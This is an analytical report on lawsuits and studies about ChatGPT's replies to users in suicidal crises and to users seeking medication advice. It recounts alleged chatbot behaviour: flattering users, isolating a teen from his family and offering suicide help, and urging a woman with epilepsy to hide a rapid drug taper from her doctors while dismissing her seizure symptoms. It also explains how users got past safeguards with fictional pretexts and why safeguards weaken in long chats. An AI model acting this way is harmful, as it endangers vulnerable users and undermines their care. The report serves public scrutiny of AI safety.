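The broadest comparison between models is still the one Cheng and colleagues published in March 2026, a month after ChatGPT dropped GPT-4o. The evidence on its successor, GPT-5, is narrower. In October 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems and gave more specific advice. It still failed to detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found it much improved in simulated crises, but weaker when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

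Both comparisons concern people in visible distress, so they don't measure how often GPT-5 sides with someone who is calm, confident and wrong, as the man who has stopped his medication may be. No comparable public figures seem to exist for the models that people use in late 2026, so we shouldn't assume that the 49-point gap applies to them or that it has closed. Any laboratory could repeat the measurement with the same three sets of messages, but it should add some unpublished ones, because developers can train models to do well on published messages.

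## Suicide risk in long conversations: Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after about seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. He was using GPT-4o, and in his last two weeks he probably used the version from late March, which was sycophantic. The update that OpenAI later withdrew for flattering users played no part, because OpenAI began releasing it thirteen days after he died. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, and no court has yet decided the case.

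### From schoolwork to confidant

Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's law firm, Edelson PC. Adam started in September 2024 with questions about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs, and also used ChatGPT to study California's driving rules. Late that autumn he wrote that he was lonely and anxious, and that he felt nothing about the recent deaths of his grandmother and his dog. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more but, according to the complaint, did not suggest a mental-health professional.

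Some of ChatGPT's early replies might look harmless in isolation. When Adam wrote that it calmed him to know he could kill himself, ChatGPT answered that many anxious people "find solace in imagining an 'escape hatch'". A therapist might say something similar, but would then ask how close he was to acting on the thought.

The replies about his family are harder to defend. After Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT wrote that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was still his friend. In late March, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

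The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT began giving him information about suicide methods in January 2025 and, five days before he died, offered to draft his suicide note. It further alleges that in his last conversation with it, ChatGPT assessed a photograph of his preparations and offered to improve them.

The family's lawyers blame changes in OpenAI's written rules. They say the rules originally required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI allegedly replaced that requirement with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to take extra care instead. The lawyers say Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, though they presumably mean messages. The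 timing is weak evidence that the February change caused the increase, because his condition was also getting worse.

Continuing the conversation can be the right choice, since a flat refusal may leave someone alone in a crisis. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of OpenAI's safety team had told The New York Times that the company deliberately trained ChatGPT not to end such conversations. The Raines want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when it turns to suicide methods, Los Angeles Times (2025) reports. This rule is narrower than refusing to discuss suicide at all, because a teenager could still say that he wants to die.

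### What the monitoring recorded

OpenAI's moderation software scored Adam's conversations as they happened. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent, according to figures from the complaint reported in Tech Policy Press. The score measures how sure the classifier is that a message concerns self-harm, not how likely the user is to die, so an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* might score highly. A single flag is therefore weak evidence of danger, but 377 in seven months, from a user who also uploaded photographs of injuries, should have alarmed anyone who saw them.

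According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This figure, too, is weaker evidence than it seems. A chatbot's replies are usually much longer than the messages they answer, and the count mixes encouragement with prevention, since the full name of the American helpline, the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, contains the word.

According to PPC Land's summary of the lawsuit, none of the flags led the system to end a conversation or direct Adam to human help. i24NEWS's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT played role in teen’s sucide* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether its alerts had prompted human review.

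OpenAI's general policy at the time makes the allegation plausible. On the day the Raines sued, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which says that classifiers block replies that break the rules but sometimes let one through because they underestimate how serious it is. If a user seems to be planning to harm somebody else, staff review the conversation and may call the police. The post mentions no such review for users who plan to harm themselves, and says that OpenAI does not refer them to the police, to protect their privacy. The software had noticed Adam's messages, so if nobody at OpenAI read them, it was probably because no procedure required it.

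### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that the full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", which had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The answer attributes the harm, to the extent that it has any cause, to Adam's "misuse" of the product. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, lists the supporting claims:

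- Adam told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun when he was 11.
- He said he had asked people he trusted for help and they had ignored him.
- He said he had raised the dose of a medicine, and that this had worsened his depression and made him suicidal.
- OpenAI's terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm, and tell them not to rely on its output as their only source of truth.

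OpenAI's filing adds that he obtained information about suicide from a website and from another AI service.

ChatGPT could have given both the referrals and the harmful replies. The complaint itself accepts that ChatGPT sent the helpline number several times, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. A hundred referrals show that the safeguard often worked as OpenAI had designed it. They also show that it kept repeating the same response long after this had stopped having any visible effect, when a school counsellor would have tried something else.

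Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it less likely that ChatGPT started the crisis. They don't show whether it made the crisis worse, and crisis safeguards exist for people with such thoughts. His breach of the terms of use may matter in court, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT replied as it did. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objects that Adam used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

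Adam's family and OpenAI quote from the same chat log. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint used selective portions of the chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In an update that December, OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The full log could show how often ChatGPT referred Adam to help in his last weeks, but not whether he would have lived without ChatGPT.

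### Why safeguards weaken as a chat grows

In its August post, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI did not explain the cause in the post, but several are plausible given how these models work.

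As a conversation grows, the operator's instructions make up less of the text that shapes the model's replies. A 500-word system prompt is a third of the text when the conversation has reached 1,000 words, and about 0.25% when it has reached 200,000. Its influence doesn't shrink in exact proportion, but far more text competes with it. Developers also probably train and test mainly on short conversations, which are cheaper to write and grade. If a conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can take in, the oldest part drops out, and that part may contain the first mention of suicide.

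The model also continues the role it has been playing. By the spring, ChatGPT had spent months playing a friend who listened to Adam without judging and understood him better than his family did. A brisk instruction to tell his mother would have been out of character. ChatGPT seems to have acquired this character gradually from its own earlier replies, unlike Chai's Eliza, whose operators gave it a character from the start.

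Chatbots can give answers they would otherwise withhold when a user claims a harmless purpose. Adam's parents say he got past the warnings by giving innocent reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character". Novelists and students also ask such questions, so a safeguard that checks one message at a time can't easily distinguish them from someone in danger. The rest of the conversation often provides clearer evidence, such as photographs of the user's own injuries. In the final exchange, Adam apparently dropped any pretence and ChatGPT replied, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it", so the fictional purpose can't explain that response.

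A chatbot's memory can carry details from one chat into the next but leave out signs of suicide risk. If the system stores that a boy likes martial arts and prefers frank answers, but not that he tried to kill himself last week, it will respond as familiarly as before but without the necessary caution. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when a user mentions suicide in one chat and later starts another. It did not announce an update for risks that emerge over time until 14 May 2026, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

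### How a small failure rate adds up

Even a safeguard that didn't weaken would fail more often in a long conversation, because it has more chances to. Suppose each reply has a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, whatever came before. The chance of at least one dangerous reply in 300 is

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

or 78 per cent. In ten replies it is only about 5 per cent. If the complaint is right, Adam reached 300 in a day.

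This calculation treats the replies as independent, like rolls of a die, but they aren't. A dangerous reply becomes part of the text that the model continues, which makes another one more likely. The risk also changes with the user's state, the subject and the length of the chat. The three invented patterns below all average 1.5 dangerous replies per 300.

| Pattern | Chance of a dangerous reply in the first 10 | Chance in all 300 | Average number, if there are any |
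|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply has the same 0.5% risk | 5% | 78% | 1.9 |
| The risk is 0.1% for 100 replies, then 0.7% | 1% | 78% | 1.9 |
| One conversation in 20 goes wrong at reply 271 and stays wrong | 0% | 5% | 30 |

A developer who tested only the first ten replies would think the second system five times safer than the first and the third one perfect. The third pattern is closest to what the Raines describe. In that pattern, 19 users in 20 get no dangerous replies, but the other user gets 30 in a row, which is probably much worse for him than one or two scattered among good ones. The 78 per cent figure is therefore a useful warning about long conversations, but not an estimate of what happened to Adam or of the risk to any other user.

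Later in 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. If the figure applies to whole conversations, up to one such conversation in 20 goes wrong. If it applies to single replies, the same formula gives a chance of up to 64 per cent of a failure within 20 replies. The formula is no more exact here than in Adam's case, but the two readings imply very different levels of reliability.

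### Sophie Rottenberg and a therapist called Harry

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health-policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. Months later, her best friend found a conversation with ChatGPT nearly 1,800 pages long on her laptop. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared it with NPR for *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*. The family chose not to sue, so the evidence comes from the chat log, which outsiders have read, rather than from a legal complaint. Reiley now campaigns for regulation.

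Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT for recipes, job applications and names for a puppy. She also gave it a popular prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist named Harry. She told Harry about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her human therapist, who did not know she was in danger. She was living with her parents, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression.

Harry's replies were much better than those the Raines quote. It told her to see a professional, make a safety plan and call the 988 lifeline. It twice refused to write her suicide note, but when she asked a third time, it wrote the one she left for her parents. Refusing does little to protect a determined user if the chatbot complies when asked again.

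NPR also showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity. She concluded that ChatGPT had answered Rottenberg's requests without attending to her state of mind. A human therapist would have addressed the suicidal thoughts first and asked when they occurred and what had triggered them. Whiteside would also have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Harry had a therapist's name and manner but did not assess her suicide risk, and it had no supervisor or colleague to consult.

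Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter's distress would have shown in her relationships and she might still be alive. She may be right, but people hid suicidal thoughts from their families and therapists long before chatbots existed, and NPR's account suggests that shame was a strong motive in her daughter's case. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it has since continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in difficult moments.

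### Mathias Habib and the newer models

Another family sued over the death of their daughter, Bowen Wan. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that she had used a model that has since been discontinued. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI removed that model, GPT-4o, from its consumer app on 13 February 2026. The spokesperson's remark implies that the danger lay largely in old models. The death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, tests that implication because he died on 22 April 2026, more than two months after the removal.

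The parents of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, sued OpenAI in October 2026. He had asked ChatGPT about homework, cameras and hiking routes for almost three years, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In January 2026 he decided to read the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius and asked whether Stoicism was a cult. The family alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him on to Nietzsche and nihilism. In a fuller statement in LBCI's *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته*, the family alleges that ChatGPT called suicide "quiet and dignified" and that the system had his age on record throughout.

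At 2.10 am on 30 March, Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. According to an interview with his father in Khaberni's *عائلة لبنانية تقاضي OPEN AI*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT answered six minutes later, "that's actual freedom". He died 23 days later. That night, the family says, ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear after his death.

The dates weaken the argument that an old model was to blame. Some of Mathias's conversations in January and early February could have involved GPT-4o, but OpenAI had withdrawn it from the app more than six weeks before the exchange on 30 March. TAG24's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and CEO Altman over ChatGPT endangering minors* reports that OpenAI had also begun estimating users' ages that January and applying extra safeguards to minors. Thubron reports that after the Raines sued, the company barred ChatGPT from discussing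 suicide with anyone under 18. If the logs are as the family describes them, a newer model broke a rule that OpenAI had made for users like Mathias.

ChatGPT normally answers within seconds, so the six-minute gap suggests that other messages came in between, and "that" in the quotation may refer to something Mathias wrote in the meantime. The family has not said publicly which model replied. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the two organisations representing them, says that ChatGPT raised the philosophical subjects "unprompted", but only the full log could confirm this. The family says a police investigation found no history of mental illness or conflict at home and named the conversations as a contributing factor. Investigators can establish what a boy read and wrote, but they have no reliable way to measure how much it influenced him.

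OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to this suit. If every allegation is true, withdrawing GPT-4o did not end the problem, but one case can't show that newer models are as dangerous as GPT-4o.

Length is also a weaker explanation here than in Adam's case, since the family describes a few conversations over three months, with no sign of excessive use. The philosophical subject may have mattered more. ChatGPT told Mathias that the unexamined life is not worth living, a saying of Socrates that many introductory courses use to encourage students to think. A 15-year-old who is considering suicide can take it to mean that their own life is not worth living, and a system that treats the chat as a philosophy lesson may not detect that risk.

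### Should a chatbot tell somebody?

Mathias's mother said she had been asleep in the same house, and that ChatGPT "had twenty-three days to warn a mother". The same complaint appears in other suits. In IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, the mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old from Montreal, alleges that her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times in the 18 months before her death and that OpenAI notified nobody. Sophie Rottenberg's parents were already supporting her and had found her a therapist, but they didn't know she was suicidal, and a message would have told them.

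There are also serious objections to alerting parents or police. People tell ChatGPT things because they expect nobody else to read them, and an alert can harm a child whose distress is caused by the parent who receives it. Police officers at the door can frighten or endanger someone in crisis. Carrier's 41 messages averaged about one a fortnight, and it isn't obvious which of them should have triggered an alert.

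False alarms would be common at ChatGPT's scale. According to OpenAI data reported by NPR, 0.15 per cent of users each week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a classifier detected 95 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 other users, it would produce 1,425 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones per million users. Roughly two in five of the families alerted would therefore get a frightening message by mistake. Even most of the correct alerts would concern people who were not about to attempt suicide.

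Human review would remove many of the errors, but it would require a large staff. NPR calculates that 0.15 per cent of 900 million weekly users is 1.35 million people a week. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would occupy about 5,600 people full time. Reviewing only minors, or only the most alarming cases, would require far fewer reviewers.

If users knew that ChatGPT might report them, some would stop confiding in it. Reiley's argument implies that they would then turn to people, in which case an alert system would help them too. But someone who already hides her thoughts from a therapist may tell nobody, and she would also lose ChatGPT's referrals. No public study seems to have measured which happens more often.

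Parents can now receive an alert from OpenAI if a child discusses suicide or self-harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Since May 2026, users can also name a Trusted Contact, whom OpenAI may notify after trained staff review the conversation. The notice gives the general reason for concern but no extracts from the chat. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the feature was a small step in the right direction. It is optional, and a user can avoid it by opening another account. A contact who declines the invitation may also add to the user's distress. OpenAI described adoption of the feature as "good" but gave NPR no figures.

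Wilcox would prefer a trained person to join the conversation and ask what is going on. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary question from a stranger instead of a call to the family or the police. The user would also have someone to talk to at two in the morning. The counsellor might still have to break confidence when a life is in immediate danger, as therapists sometimes do. The case for telling a parent is much stronger for a 15-year-old who asks whether he should kill himself than for an adult, unless the conversation suggests that home is unsafe. The procedure would also have to start with the first such question, because there may be fewer than 23 days to intervene.

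## Medication advice: Bowen Wan and other health cases

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died on or about 12 February 2026, two days after her last dose of an epilepsy drug. She had come off the drug on a schedule that ChatGPT drew up. Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 27 October 2026. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

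The evidence is unusually good for such a recent case. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, far more than the extracts a plaintiff's lawyer would choose. The Indian Express' *When ChatGPT's medical advice led to tragedy* reprints the Times's account. However, the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses. Wan wrote at least some of the messages in Chinese, so the wording of quotations varies slightly between reports.

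### A tablet cutter

Wan had had epilepsy since she was 14. A drug that had controlled it for more than a decade stopped working, and in 2021 she went on disability leave from Amazon. She rarely left her flat. By 2025 she was sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week and had told it she was starting to see it as a friend.

That May, Wan worried that a newly prescribed antidepressant would slow her thinking. ChatGPT helped her write to her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, to request a different drug at a very low dose. He agreed to the drug but told her that such a low dose was unlikely to help. ChatGPT then suggested that she let him prescribe what he liked and "start microdosing as you see fit". When Wan proposed cutting the tablets without telling him, ChatGPT replied, "Yes, you can absolutely do that." It added that some doctors tacitly allowed this "self-initiated dosage adjustment",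 a term that several medical professionals told the Times they had never heard.

IBTimes UK's *Don't Tell Your Doctor* says in summary that the chatbot advised her to divide tablets secretly. In the fuller account, the chatbot brought up the smaller dose, she brought up keeping it secret, and the chatbot approved. It also discouraged her from asking for a liquid version, saying that might "trigger resistance" from the doctor. By the summer she was using a tablet cutter without her neurologist's knowledge.

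### From 400 milligrams to zero

In November 2025 Amazon told Wan that it would eliminate her job. To stay in the United States she needed a new one by mid-February, which meant long technical interviews in English. She was taking 400 mg of lamotrigine a day, her seizures had fallen to a few a month, and she believed the drug was impairing her speech. This was a reasonable concern to raise with a neurologist. Both seizure drugs and seizures can slow people's thinking, and the neurologist could have tried to find out which was responsible.

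In January, she asked ChatGPT about reducing her dose to 300 mg, and it called the idea reasonable and "entirely achievable". When she asked about 200 mg, and then how fast and how low she could go, it drafted new schedules and predicted how her English would improve. Within hours it had stopped suggesting that she consult a doctor and was praising her for no longer "relying on a doctor's prescription". The final plan took her to zero in about 25 days, which suited her immigration deadline. Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) also reports an allegation that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions.

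The American prescribing information for lamotrigine recommends stopping in steps over at least two weeks, so a chatbot could have based the 25-day plan on a reliable source. But two weeks is a minimum, and the guidance assumes that a doctor has already decided the patient should stop. Poolos said that patients he clears to stop a seizure drug reduce it over months, under observation, and that he would not have considered taking someone with Wan's history off the drug. "That would be malpractice," he told the Times.

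Her symptoms began on the fourth day.

| What Wan reported | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| Day 4: she could not make sense of what she was reading | Her brain was "shifting from drug control" to its own rhythm |
| Day 5: she was on the couch, then in bed, and didn't know how she had decided to move | A "low-power mode" before sleep |
| A "strange, otherworldly" sensation | Without the drug she could think about time, death and identity |
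| Early February: on the phone, she heard her father but could not follow him or find words | "There's no need to worry too much about your health" |
| 11 February: a pain in her head | "Not dangerous", and a sign of her brain rebuilding |

All but the last can be signs of a focal seizure, in which the abnormal activity stays in one part of the brain. Wan recognised the second as similar to her earlier seizures. ChatGPT interpreted every symptom as part of the recovery, and on that reading none could be a reason to stop.

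The Times counted at least 158 occasions when she expressed concern about the taper, or about six a day if they all occurred during the taper. When she wrote that she was "a little scared", ChatGPT answered, "You have absolutely no need to worry." According to Cox Media Group, it occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly did not. The complaint alleges that before an appointment with her primary-care doctor, ChatGPT instructed her, "Do not mention Lam reduction plan." ChatGPT also praised her for declining a blood test that could have revealed her falling drug level.

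Shortly before she died, Wan asked whether she should start taking lamotrigine again. iDNES.cz's *AI místo lékaře. ChatGPT navedl ženu k vysazení léků, skončilo to tragédií* reports that the chatbot told her to stay at 0 mg the next day. Restarting lamotrigine at a full dose after a long enough gap can cause a dangerous rash. The chatbot should have told her to call the epilepsy clinic at once.

OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". It noted that it had since withdrawn GPT-4o, the model Wan used, and said that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care and that newer versions are better at recognising when somebody needs urgent attention. Erzen reports in *ChatGPT Medical Advice Led to Woman’s Epilepsy Death, Lawsuit Alleges* that Wan still had GPT-4o because she paid $200 a month for the top subscription. OpenAI had announced on 29 January, in the middle of her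 taper, that it would retire the model, and it removed GPT-4o from the app the day after she died.

### What the record cannot settle about cause

The medical examiner attributed Wan's death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), meaning a sudden death in a person with epilepsy that no other cause, such as an injury, explains. Doctors do not fully understand the mechanism, according to NDTV's *Woman Dies After Allegedly Reducing Epilepsy Medication On ChatGPT's Advice*, but frequent convulsive seizures are an important risk factor. Erzen writes that Wan died from a seizure, which goes further than the reported finding. She may well have had one, since most witnessed SUDEP deaths follow a seizure, but she was alone, so no one saw whether she did.

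A test after her death found lamotrigine at about a fifth of the lower limit of the usual therapeutic range. This supports the logs, which show her following the schedule, but it can't establish that the low level caused her death. SUDEP kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, including some who take every tablet, and is more common among those who, like Wan, still have seizures on treatment.

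A rough calculation shows how much turns on a number nobody has for her. If coming off the drug multiplied her risk of dying in those weeks by k, the probability that the withdrawal made the difference is

1 − 1/k

or 50 per cent if k is 2, and 80 per cent if k is 5. The closest trial evidence comes from Ryvlin, Cucherat and Rheims (2011), who pooled 112 trials in which patients with uncontrolled epilepsy had either an extra drug or a placebo added to their treatment. Definite or probable SUDEP occurred at 0.9 per 1,000 patient-years on effective doses and 6.9 on placebo. That ratio would put the probability at 87 per cent. But those patients were adding a drug, not withdrawing one, and the analysis rests on about 20 deaths. It makes the withdrawal the likelier explanation without proving it.

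It is unclear whether she would have stopped the drug without ChatGPT. Her father knew that she had sometimes adjusted her medicines when she disliked their effects, and she raised the idea of a lower dose herself. But she first asked about a dose of 300 mg, well above zero. Her father recalls her saying she had cut her dose by a quarter at a time when the schedule would have taken her much lower, so she may have been hiding the plan from him too. Her 158 expressions of concern are the strongest evidence that the chatbot mattered, because each time she might have abandoned the plan if it had answered differently.

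### OpenAI's rulebook and the comparison with copyright

The family's lawyers base part of their case on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. According to IBTimes UK, they argue that it does not let users override its limits on copyrighted text but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. They write in the complaint that "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed."

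This describes the ranking accurately. The edition of 18 December 2025, in force when Wan began the taper, gives each rule a level of authority that determines who may change it. Neither users nor outside developers can change the rule on creators' rights. The rule headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice" has a lower level, developer, so a company building a product for a clinic, for example, may relax it.

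But a user can't relax the rule. Business Standard's *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT advice* describes the existing protection as warnings that users can override, but the Model Spec didn't let Wan override this rule. The ordinary ChatGPT app has no outside developer who could relax it either. GPT-4o should have given her information, made clear that it was not a licensed practitioner and referred her to one. The Model Spec also has a rule, which no user can change, that the model should try to prevent imminent real-world harm. That rule plainly applies to a woman with epilepsy who loses stretches of time while cutting her medication.

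The lower ranking therefore probably didn't cause the failure. GPT-4o broke rules that already applied to it, and ranking one of them higher would not have made the model follow it. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, long before writing that edition.

The lawyers' comparison is more persuasive if it is about enforcement. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) describes it that way, as an allegation that OpenAI enforced its copyright limits more rigorously. A company can check a reply for copied text by comparing it with the original, without relying on the model's judgement. Medical advice is harder to recognise, though software could probably have detected a table of daily doses of a named prescription drug.

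Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have barred people from using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a professional is appropriately involved. When social-media posts claimed that ChatGPT would stop discussing health, Karan Singhal, who leads the company's health work, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. On paper, then, Wan broke the policy by using ChatGPT for medical advice, even though ChatGPT continued to provide it.

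### What a hard limit would cost patients

The family wants medical advice, particularly about prescription drugs, to be off-limits. The cost depends heavily on how widely OpenAI would draw that limit.

A ban on all medical advice would block replies that help people. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) describes how Bethany Crystal woke from a nap with red spots on her legs, and ChatGPT told her that she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. Crystal believes that ChatGPT saved her life. Whether or not it did, telling her to get examined was good advice. According to OpenAI, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and some of them have no doctor to ask.

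Even a ban limited to prescription drugs would block some helpful advice. In *Debugging my doctor*, a patient writing as papercuts credits ChatGPT with revealing that a medicine was causing strange new symptoms and that a doctor had made them worse by reducing the dose abruptly. The doctor had insisted that the drug could not be responsible, although its warnings listed those effects. Only the patient's side of this story is public. It begins much as Wan's did, with somebody who feels that a drug is harming them and that the doctor isn't listening. A chatbot could not determine from the first few messages which patient is right.

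The model could still respond appropriately to both patients. A workable limit would bar it from writing a personal dosing schedule, or approving a change to one, without the prescriber. It could explain side effects, warn of the dangers of stopping a medication, and repeat a leaflet's instructions about a missed tablet. The patient with the bad prescription could still have learned what to tell another doctor. This rule would most hurt people who can't reach any prescriber, so the model would need to refer them to a pharmacist or an emergency line.

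Even this limit would leave a gap. Wan used ChatGPT's help with messages to Poolos, which looks like the safest kind of assistance, to obtain tablets that she planned to cut.

### Sam Nelson, Scott Winters and a case of bromide poisoning

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian student, died on 31 May 2025 of what Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* calls an accidental overdose. His parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT at first declined to discuss recreational drug use, but began advising him on what to take and how much after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o. According to PPC Land (2026), they describe the advice as personalised in their complaint and accuse OpenAI of deliberately removing safety measures to increase engagement.

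OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* notes that OpenAI published an update on risks that emerge over time after the suit was filed. The update came only two days later, too soon for the suit to have prompted the work behind it.

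If ChatGPT had refused to answer, it would have withheld the dose, but Nelson might still have taken the drug. Drug services give safety information to people who are going to use drugs anyway, because withholding it can leave them worse off. Their staff can also notice that a client is using more each month and try to get him into treatment. Nelson's mother's complaint is partly that ChatGPT "ignored the increasing risk he faced".

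Scott Winters, a pastor from Florida, survived a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in 2025 and sued in July 2026 over reassurance he had received from ChatGPT. The chatbot initially told him to see a physician, but the suit alleges that it dropped this advice in later conversations and played down his symptoms, according to eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. When church members urged him to go to hospital, it allegedly wrote that most people "simply don't understand" his recovery at home. It also appealed to his faith, telling him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail", Quartz (2026) reports.

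Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) opens with a chatbot message praising a man's "careful recliner-based micro-recovery". The phrase resembles advice for people with chronic fatigue syndrome, who learn to ration their activity because overexertion can cause a long relapse. But this man was at risk of blood clots, and the advice was potentially dangerous because clots form more easily when someone sits still for long periods. If he followed it, it may have raised his risk as well as delaying his care. A limit on prescription advice would not have blocked the message.

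According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that it is misguided to blame chatbots alone for mishaps in a person's own care. The church members' warnings partly support him, because Winters had other advice and did not take it. But the suit claims that ChatGPT argued against that advice.

The medical evidence in the bromide case is excellent, but there is almost no evidence about the chatbot's role. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Seattle doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He soon began hallucinating and tried to escape. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium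 bromide for three months. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of about 7 mg. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that context matters but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. He could have received a similar answer, but their test doesn't establish that he did. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so he may have mistaken a correct answer about chemistry for dietary advice. With the log, the doctors could have determined whether the chatbot had recommended eating bromide or had failed to ask how he planned to use it.

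### The Oxford trial: good models, poor results

None of these cases can show how chatbots affect ordinary patients. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain short written scenarios, ten in all. They asked what might be wrong and what care to seek, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine. Doctors had agreed the right answers beforehand.

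| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | About 47% | No worse than chatbot users |

The model could name the condition 19 times in 20 when given the full scenario at once, but people using it were worse at naming the condition than people without a model. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important information. A person has to know that a stiff neck is worth mentioning alongside a headache. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was told to seek emergency care.

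Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, or slightly more. Users included one in their final answers only about half as often. The chatbots typically offered several possibilities, some of them wrong, and users had no good way to choose between them. If 70 per cent of conversations contain the right answer and half of those users keep it, 35 per cent of all users end up with it. A better-informed model would raise only the 70 per cent figure.

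The participants were healthy people acting out a scenario, and may have described it less fully than a person in pain would. All three models are now old. A newer model that asks questions before answering, as a good doctor does when patients leave things out, might recover much of the loss.

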